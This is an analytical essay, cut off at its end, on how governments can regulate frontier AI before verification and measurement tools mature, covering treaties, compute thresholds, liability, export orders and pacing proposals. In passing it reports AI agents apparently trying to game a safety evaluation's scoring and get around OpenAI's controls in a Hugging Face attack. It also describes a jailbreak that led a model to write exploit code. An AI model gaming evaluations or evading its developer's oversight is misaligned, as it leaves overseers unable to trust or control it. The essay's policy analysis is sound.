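This advice is too strict as a general rule, since American limits on car exhaust helped bring an unfinished technique into use. A domestic law could plausibly do the same for chip meters, because only a few companies make advanced chips. The advice suits treaties much better. Nobody can fine a superpower for missing a deadline, and China would have little reason to trust a meter that an American company designed under American law.

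Waiting for the research also leaves little time to put on-chip mechanisms in place. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be in place roughly between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. States can impose such mechanisms only while chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari thinks that concentration could break down by about 2032 or last until about 2036.

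### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has drafted an agreement for governments that can't wait for verification hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models could stay in use, even those trained with more compute than the new limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

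The draft assumes that the parties don't trust each other. It lets the United States and China each verify compliance without relying on the other's findings or on a neutral agency. Their intelligence services would use supply records, power consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers to look for chips. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. As the coalition developed tamper-resistant meters, it could allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections.

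Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. If it reaches half that speed in practice, the time 16 of them need to reach the ban is:

10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

One small group of chips is therefore not much of a threat. But 50 groups linked over the internet could do the same work in about a month if the connections didn't slow them down. Today's connections would slow them down, though start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary connections. So the agreement would depend on finding most of the chips, not only those in big clusters.

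Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could otherwise make a permitted training run as powerful as a banned one. This seems the hardest part to verify, since a mathematician can devise a better algorithm without a data centre. They believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede the political will doesn't exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful AI and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors.

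### How governments limited nuclear tests

Nuclear testing is the best-known case of governments negotiating a limit while the methods for checking it were still immature. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study whether anyone could detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that about 170 land-based monitoring posts and some ships could identify most explosions down to 5 kilotons, and that inspectors could investigate the doubtful cases.

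Their confidence faded when new data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Physicists also calculated that a bomb in a large cavity would produce a much weaker signal. The two sides then disagreed about inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

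The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect a violation with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal. The United States was by then funding a large seismology research programme, including a worldwide network of standard seismographs.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They said they would observe the limit from 1976, but did not ratify the treaty until 1990, after agreeing on better measurements at the test sites. Before then, American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because they had misjudged how the rock under its main test site carried seismic waves. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has never entered into force, but its monitoring network detected North Korea's first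 test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton.

Better seismology made lower limits practical, which supports the case for funding verification tools. But it did not produce agreement by itself, and two of the three treaties came before the sides had agreed on how to check everything that mattered. The 1963 treaty also had a serious drawback. Both superpowers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

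### How visible is a training run?

An explosion sends waves through the earth that distant instruments can record. A training run produces no such waves, but its building needs power and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. The amount of power and heat depends on the size of the run. Over 100 days, at the same speed as before, one H100 completes about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations.

| Limit on training | H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Approximate power, with cooling |
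|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 230 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 23,000 | 32 megawatts |

A site that draws 32 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records, but one that draws 0.3 megawatts would not stand out, because many factories use more than that. Negotiators on AI therefore face the same trade-off as those who negotiated the 1974 limit on nuclear tests, because a low limit is harder to verify than a high one. Unlike a limit in kilotons, though, a limit on training compute would have to fall as algorithms improved, which would make it harder to verify.

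Even when a data centre is visible, inspectors can't tell from power readings alone whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation, so they would have to go inside. A finished model is also much easier to hide than a bomb, because someone can copy its weights.

### Acting on partial evidence

Scher and colleagues think that inspections, intelligence and informants are enough to begin with. Ansari's ratings partly support this view, since on-site inspection is both usable now and one of the central mechanisms for a treaty. Because no hardware will resist every attack by a state, Ansari recommends making tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do. Dean Ball, who has argued for regulating companies instead of models and now works at OpenAI, signed the July letter. He suggests starting with only the United States and China.

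Several weak methods can also deter cheating when combined. If four methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret programme and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But a state careful enough to hide its chips from satellites will probably also watch its staff, so the real figure would be lower.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of relying on such methods. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Whistleblowers may be even scarcer in AI if, as the July signatories expect, AI systems take over much of the research and a secret project needs fewer people.

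How much verification matters depends on what a state could gain by cheating before it was caught. One hidden nuclear test would hardly have changed the balance between countries with thousands of warheads. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If a secret training run could produce a decisive advantage in that time, evidence that arrived a year later would be of little use. If it would produce only a somewhat better model, the other side could respond by leaving the agreement, so both could reasonably accept weaker verification.

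## What can governments require without mature technical tools?

A government has far more ways to check on a company in its own territory than on a rival state. It can demand documents, question staff under oath and punish anyone who lies. It can therefore base rules on facts that officials can establish without new technical tools.

| Requirement | Fact an official must check | What makes it hard |
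|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Whether the plan is public | Judging whether the company follows it |
| Report incidents | When the company discovered the incident | Companies can miss incidents |
| Protect whistleblowers | Why the company punished an employee | The company can offer another reason |
| Answer demands for information | Whether the answer is true and complete | Officials have to understand it |
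| Pay for harm | Whether the company's carelessness caused it | Care and cause can both be technical questions |
| Carry insurance | Whether the company has a policy | Insurers have to price the risk |
| Get a licence | Whether the company had one before release | Someone must decide who deserves one |
| Avoid a banned use | Whether the system does the banned thing | It may do so only occasionally |
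| Obey export controls | Who received the technology | Online users can hide who they are |
| Halt development | Whether the company is still improving models | Improvement can look like ordinary service |

### Safety plans, incidents and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no standards for what companies disclose. They only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The state could therefore enforce the duty as soon as it took effect on 1 January 2026, even though nobody can say how good a plan has to be. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

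A company can also face a penalty of up to $1 million for a materially false statement about its compliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). This penalty is harder to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a rogue model at that level of cybersecurity risk, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous". The law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because these are harder to violate than precise ones.

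Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report can be short. Under the regulation reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. But Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law doesn't define "discover". A company with poor monitoring discovers and reports fewer incidents, and does so later.

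Deciding what counts as an incident can take technical work too. Most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Somebody has to read the agents' logs to find that out, and the company reads them first. Companies file these reports confidentially, and critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law does not provide full public visibility.

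Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, requires an anonymous channel inside the company and lets employees sue over retaliation. Once an employee proves a violation, the company has to show it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. Judges settle disputes like this in every industry, mostly from emails and testimony, without having to decide whether the employee was right about the model.

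Officials can also ask companies for information. The European Commission sent its first demands for information to providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and the AI Act lets it fine a provider that gives a false or incomplete answer. The same month, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they relied on existing consumer protection and data privacy laws, so they didn't have to wait for a law on AI.

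Their letter also shows how easily officials can misjudge a technical event. It describes the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety evaluation. METR, which later examined the agents' messages and reasoning, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. A government can demand such records immediately, but it still needs someone who can interpret them.

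### What a court has to decide

Liability lets people who suffer harm, or a state acting for them, sue the company responsible. The legislature doesn't have to specify a test or a safeguard in advance. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman personally and five OpenAI entities. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state claims negligence, deceptive practices and breaches of product liability law, and seeks civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13.

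The deception claim may be the easiest to decide, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew. Negligence is harder because the court has to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done and whether that would have prevented the harm.

American judges sometimes approach reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

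cost of precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a developer decided against a $20 million filter, and someone then used its model to cause $10 billion in damage. The filter was worth buying if it would have cut the chance of that harm by more than 0.2 percentage points. One expert testifies that it would have cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, and another says from 0.1% to 0.05%. The developer was careless if the first expert is right, but not if the second is. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, but they have to weigh the same factors, and nobody has a reliable way to measure these probabilities.

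A court could look at what other developers do instead, but following common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. Liability can therefore push AI companies to use safeguards that already exist. It gives them less reason to invent new ones, since a company isn't careless for failing to use something nobody has made.

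A legislature could avoid the question of care by making developers pay for any harm their models cause, however careful they were. That would give them a stronger reason to invent better safeguards. But a court would still have to establish that the model caused the harm, and for biological weapons this could be very difficult. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. If the same ratio held for attacks, then for every 100 attackers who would have succeeded without a model, 140 would succeed with one. The model would be the cause in 40 of those 140 cases, or 29%. American courts require a probability above 50% in most civil cases, so the victims would lose. At the upper end of the researchers' range, 2.62, the share would be 62%, enough for the victims to win.

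A real court would have evidence about the particular attacker as well as averages. His chat logs might show that he was stuck for weeks until the model told him what he was doing wrong. This is an advantage over a capability test before release, which has to cover every kind of user. But the logs exist only if the company kept them, and nobody has them if the attacker downloaded the weights and ran the model himself.

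Compensation also depends on the company having enough money. A government could require developers to carry insurance, and an official would only need to see the policy to check compliance. The insurer, however, would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. To cover a $50 billion loss, the policy should cost at least $50 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and at least $500,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers had hardly any accidents to learn from and would cover only $60 million per plant, so the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total.

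### Bans on a use

Some restrictions are easy to check because they concern what a product visibly does. In September 2026 California passed Adam's Law, which covers chatbots that people use for companionship. By default, the law limits a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications. An inspector could check the time limits by opening a child's account and timing how long the chatbot stays available.

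The hard part is knowing which users are children. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that California's law makes operators either determine users' ages by specified methods or apply the children's protections to everyone. A company that can't check ages well can therefore still comply by applying rules meant for children to its adult customers too.

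Bans on certain content are harder to check because a model may produce it only sometimes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating xAI after its chatbot Grok made sexualised images of adults and possibly of minors. The company says it introduced measures in January to refuse such requests. Bonta wants confirmation that the unlawful practices have stopped, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Investigators can't prove this by testing Grok, although a single image would be enough to prove a violation. If they made 1,000 requests and Grok refused them all, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 3,000 images per million requests.

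### Fable 5 and the export order

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two companies' models without a settled standard for how dangerous a model had to be to warrant restrictions. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all users worldwide.

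The department cited export law as its basis and used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the authority at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

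The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful that existing export rules cover access to a model. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that answering a prompt counts as an export. A user receives text, not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but the rules don't normally treat a merely possible disclosure as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law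 didn't cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

The evidence was also disputed. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal details of one narrow technique.

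Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and strongly wanted the order lifted, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the Amazon report showed a flaw in Fable's safeguards but no new danger from attackers. Sacks stressed that the safeguard had failed, while Anthropic stressed how little an attacker would gain, so they were partly answering different questions.

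Before the order, officials had no agreed standard for deciding which of these should matter. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on what it adds. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over flaws this narrow "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

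The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The order therefore produced a stronger safeguard within weeks, but the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and other models might do most of what the order stopped anyway.

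### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to organisations that the government had approved, about 20 according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. This time the government issued no order. OpenAI said it had agreed to a request, and described a process in which it shared customers' names and the government responded. But refusing would have been risky after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

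Officials were worried about Sol's cyber abilities. OpenAI's own tests had not put Sol at the company's Critical level. Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* notes that the criteria for approving customers were unclear.

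President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of cyber ability. The tests and the scheme were not due for 60 days. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

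Critics thought a licensing system was emerging anyway. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote Dean Ball's complaint that the informal regime had "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off. Dario Amodei had similarly argued, days before the order against his company, that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism.

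An official can check in a minute whether a company has a licence. A licensing law could also immediately guarantee companies written reasons, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, since none of these requires better tests. Anthropic would have benefited from all three. But the law would still have to state what makes a model too dangerous to license, and existing capability tests can't support a precise answer.

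### Slowing down by counting chips

A government could also slow all frontier developers at once. In August 2026, about a week after AI company employees asked for tools to pace the frontier, forecasters at the AI Futures Project suggested ways for the United States to start doing this alone. *How to pace the US frontier* claims the government could act with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time".

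The simplest option is a temporary halt on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap.

A longer-lasting rule would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. Alternatively, the government could forbid companies to use any model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training. In December 2026, for example, researchers could use only models that had finished training by March. This would delay when a new model could help build, or sabotage, its successor.

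The group prefers a rule that limits risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might allow each company up to 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group accepts that this option needs more preparation than the others.

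The claim that little preparation is necessary is strongest for the halt and the 70% share. An auditor has to separate customers' requests from everything else, and can use invoices to help do this. Suppose a company uses a million chip-hours a day and reports that 700,000 went to customers, who paid for 7 trillion tokens. The report is correct if each chip produces 10 million tokens an hour. If each chip produces 12 million, the customers needed only about 583,000 chip-hours. The company has hidden the other 117,000, which would raise its share for capability research from 5% to nearly 17%. An auditor inside the company could catch this by measuring the chips' speed. That requires access and some engineering, but little judgement about the purpose of research.

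However, a developer might pay a customer to generate training data with its model and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, so auditors would have to trace where training data came from. The group suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Even under a full halt, engineers could find more efficient ways to run existing models.

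The proposal requires companies to publish the code and results of research done with the 25% share of compute. Otherwise auditors would have to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, which is often impossible because the same experiment can do both. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published its work. But companies couldn't publish everything without revealing how their models work, so somebody would have to approve exceptions. The group suggests starting at about 5%, low enough that some cheating would be tolerable, and raising the share once the process for approving exceptions works.

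The nine-month rule needs the most classification of the three. A model's age can be hard to check, because a company might retrain a ten-month-old model this week and still call it old. Auditors would also have to decide whether each use counts as AI research. Asking a new model to fix a billing program clearly doesn't count, but asking it to speed up a program that the billing and research teams both use is harder to classify. The group thinks this kind of judgement "seems doable with some iteration", which is reasonable but implies that it needs preparation.

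The legal case for the claim is also weaker than the engineering case. The group assumes that the federal government would impose the rules and concedes that some may need approval from Congress. The dispute over Fable suggests that the government could, with some difficulty, use its existing powers to restrict who uses a model. It would have to stretch those powers much further to dictate how a company divides its own chips.

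DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order frontier developers to install a means of slowing or shutting down their systems. An official could check compliance by ordering a drill. But someone still has to notice a problem before anyone can respond to it by slowing or stopping a system. The states' letter to OpenAI cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the company didn't notice the Hugging Face attack for a week.

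### Speed and its costs

Governments can impose these measures quickly because officials don't have to measure danger first, but for the same reason the measures often stop harmless work too. A halt that sends all compute to outside customers would stop safety research unless the government exempted it and found a way to police the exemption. When Fable went offline, people who used it to find and repair faults in their own software also lost access.

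A fixed share of compute also slows companies at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project expects most of the delay to come while models are still relatively weak, but it would be more useful later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. A limit on risk would avoid this, because a company could move faster whenever it showed that doing so was safe.

However, the more a rule depends on judging danger, the more room it gives officials to favour one company over another. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with cyber abilities like Fable's, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting in court. A compute rule would apply to both Anthropic and its competitors, and an auditor could show from the records if officials had failed to enforce it against one of them. But the rule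 would restrict a developer with good safeguards as much as one with none, so neither would gain anything under it by making its next model safer.

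## Should governments wait until the science matures?

Current measures often stop harmless work too, so a government might prefer to wait until researchers can measure danger more precisely. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023), then British prime minister, asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He proposed no law, but he set up the AI Safety Institute, now called AISI, to test models for the government, which meant paying for the science while waiting.

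Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view of the science "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His reply is a good one for unfair hiring software, which an auditor can check with simple arithmetic, but it is weaker for frontier models, whose dangers were hard to measure in 2023 and still are.

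### What an early rule can get wrong

California nearly adopted the kind of law Sunak avoided. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to give the state their safety plans and be able to turn off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

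In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions while ignoring small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. The public could then have felt safer than it was. But he also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so he was rejecting this bill more than early regulation in general.

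A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but uses the same compute threshold, so the delay didn't fix the failure to cover small models.

Early rules can also favour large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. The American state laws avoid most of this problem with their revenue thresholds, though dangerous models from smaller companies then face lighter duties. A bad rule can also be hard to repeal, because companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too.

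Business groups still argue for waiting. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, called the state's bill on AI auditors premature. President Trump opposes regulation for a different reason. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. No scientific result would change that view, so it isn't an argument for waiting.

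### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the dilemma may be most apparent in AI.

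Publishing a model's weights is an extreme example of how waiting for evidence can leave governments with fewer options. Before publication, the developer can withhold the weights, but nobody knows how people would misuse them. A year after publication, there may be good evidence of misuse, but thousands of people may have copies that no government can recall.

People who want governments to wait stress how little is known about a technology early on, while people who want them to act stress how hard it becomes to control later. Collingridge advised keeping a technology easy to change, because forecasts of its effects are so often wrong. That would favour delaying the publication of model weights, because publication, unlike a delay, can't be reversed. His advice also counts against rules that are hard to change.

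### A crude rule now or a precise one later

A hypothetical example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose AI causes $L billion of harm each year for five years. A crude rule prevents 40% of the harm and costs $2 billion a year in compliance and lost products. After two years, researchers finish a tool that makes a precise rule possible. The precise rule prevents 80% of the harm and costs $1 billion a year.

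A government that waits gets three years of the precise rule:

3 × (0.8L − 1) = 2.4L − 3

A government that starts with the crude rule and replaces it after two years gets:

2 × (0.4L − 2) + 3 × (0.8L − 1) = 3.2L − 7

Starting early is better when L exceeds 5, the point at which the crude rule prevents more harm than it costs. But if the government can never replace the crude rule, it gets:

5 × (0.4L − 2) = 2L − 10

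This is less than the result of waiting, however large L is.

| Policy | Net benefit | If L = 4 | If L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the precise rule | 2.4L − 3 | 6.6 | 21 |
| Start crude, replace after two years | 3.2L − 7 | 5.8 | 25 |
| Start crude, never replace | 2L − 10 | −2 | 10 |

A legislature seldom knows whether its successors will replace a rule. If L is 10, starting early is the better choice only if the chance of replacement is above 73%. The required chance falls as the harm grows, but never below one in three.

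A crude rule can also give people false assurance. If they relax because a law exists, and the rule therefore prevents only 20% of the harm, starting early is worthwhile only if L exceeds 10.

All this assumes that the tool arrives after two years whatever the government does. Suppose instead that it takes four years without a law, because few companies have a reason to build it. Waiting then yields only 0.8L − 1. Starting with a crude rule and replacing it after two years is better once L exceeds 2.5, and even a crude rule that nobody can replace is better once L exceeds 7.5. Waiting yields the same result if the tool arrives on time but the legislature needs two more years to pass a law that uses it.

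A crude law could also delay the tool, for example if researchers spend their time helping companies pass a crude test. If the tool takes four years with the law and two without it, starting early yields 2.4L − 9, which is 6 less than waiting, whatever the value of L.

Whether governments should wait therefore depends on how large the harm is, whether legislatures can replace crude rules, and whether the tools will be developed without a law requiring them.

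### How much evidence of harm is enough?

L can stand for an expected harm. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $10 billion a year, so L is 10 and the government should start early. If the chance is 0.3%, L is 3 and the government should wait. No existing test can tell these two chances apart. If a government thinks them equally likely, L averages 6.5, which is just high enough to justify starting early, so not knowing which chance is right isn't enough reason to wait.

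Sceptics reply that such percentages are guesswork, and that a law needs firmer support. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to understand AI's marginal risk before they made new rules. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines.

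Measurement is sensible, but a government that insists on proof before acting may get it too late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Transformer points out that, ideally, nobody will ever have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe.

Evidence since Lofgren's letter has made the case for waiting weaker for cyberattacks than it was in 2024. Models have broken into real organisations during tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), though the reports came without a breakdown and better detection may explain some of the rise. The evidence is less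 clear for biological weapons, since the one large laboratory trial neither showed nor ruled out a substantial benefit to novices.

### Rules that produce evidence

Many people who call for evidence-based policy want governments to do more than wait. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of risk. They have since put more emphasis on gathering that evidence, and want policy to produce it as well as use it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release.

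Bommasani and his co-authors also want legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Researchers often have to get round a model's safeguards to measure how easily people can misuse it. That usually breaks the company's terms of service, so they risk a ban or a lawsuit. Bommasani and his co-authors would also strengthen other defences, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials, which would be useful even if AI turned out to add little danger.

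Casper and colleagues agree on the need to produce evidence but worry that a high standard of proof will prevent governments from collecting it. Companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to reveal. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

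Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to record risks. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, since the records would supply the missing evidence.

They list 15 regulatory goals of the second kind, including:

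- registration of frontier models
- risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders
- reports on security, compute and shutdown procedures
- protection for whistleblowers
- reports of serious incidents
- a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors

By their count, the EU fully met nine of the goals in February 2025. The UK and the United States each met one because they had a government AI institute. California has since passed laws on several others.

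This is the best answer to Sunak's question, because officials can enforce most of these duties without understanding the model. But Casper and colleagues make the 15 goals sound more alike than they are. Registration costs almost nothing, while outside risk assessments still lack agreed criteria, and labeling AI-generated content requires a technical method as well as paperwork. Companies can also fill the required documents with vague promises, as the dispute over OpenAI's framework suggests.

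Their comparison with tobacco is less persuasive. They show that a cancer doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965 sounded much like Lofgren in 2024, and that industries have often asked for more research to delay regulation. They also report that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. Several have since listed such ties. These are reasons to check who is asking for evidence. But tobacco's critics were right because smoking causes cancer, and that can't show whether AI is as dangerous as its critics fear.

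Another compromise is the if-then commitment, in which a developer agrees to add a specific protection if a test finds that a model has a specific ability. Transformer argues that companies should be required to make and keep such commitments, but that it is too early for a law to specify what they should be. It warns that if legislators start only after a model has the ability in question, they could take another 24 months to finish. An if-then law would remove most of that delay, though it would still depend on imperfect capability tests.

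### Do legislatures replace crude rules?

The fear that early AI laws will be permanent looks exaggerated, because AI rules have been easy to change so far. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI after 15 months. New York overhauled its RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU amended its AI Act within two years of adopting it.

The calculation requires replacing crude measurements with better ones, but none of these changes did that. The EU used its amendment to postpone the high-risk rules. New York kept a compute threshold, and the EU's appears unchanged, although the Commission can update it without a new act of Parliament.

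A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, would force legislators to decide whether to keep the law. But opponents would only have to block the renewal, and the public could lose a crude protection before a better one exists.

A precise rule may also achieve less than its designers expect. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024, only a few of them from industry, and found broad agreement that a law's survival depends more on enforcement than on its technical details. If the experts are right, a government that waits for better techniques but doesn't hire inspectors will gain little from the delay.

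### Three years of waiting in Britain

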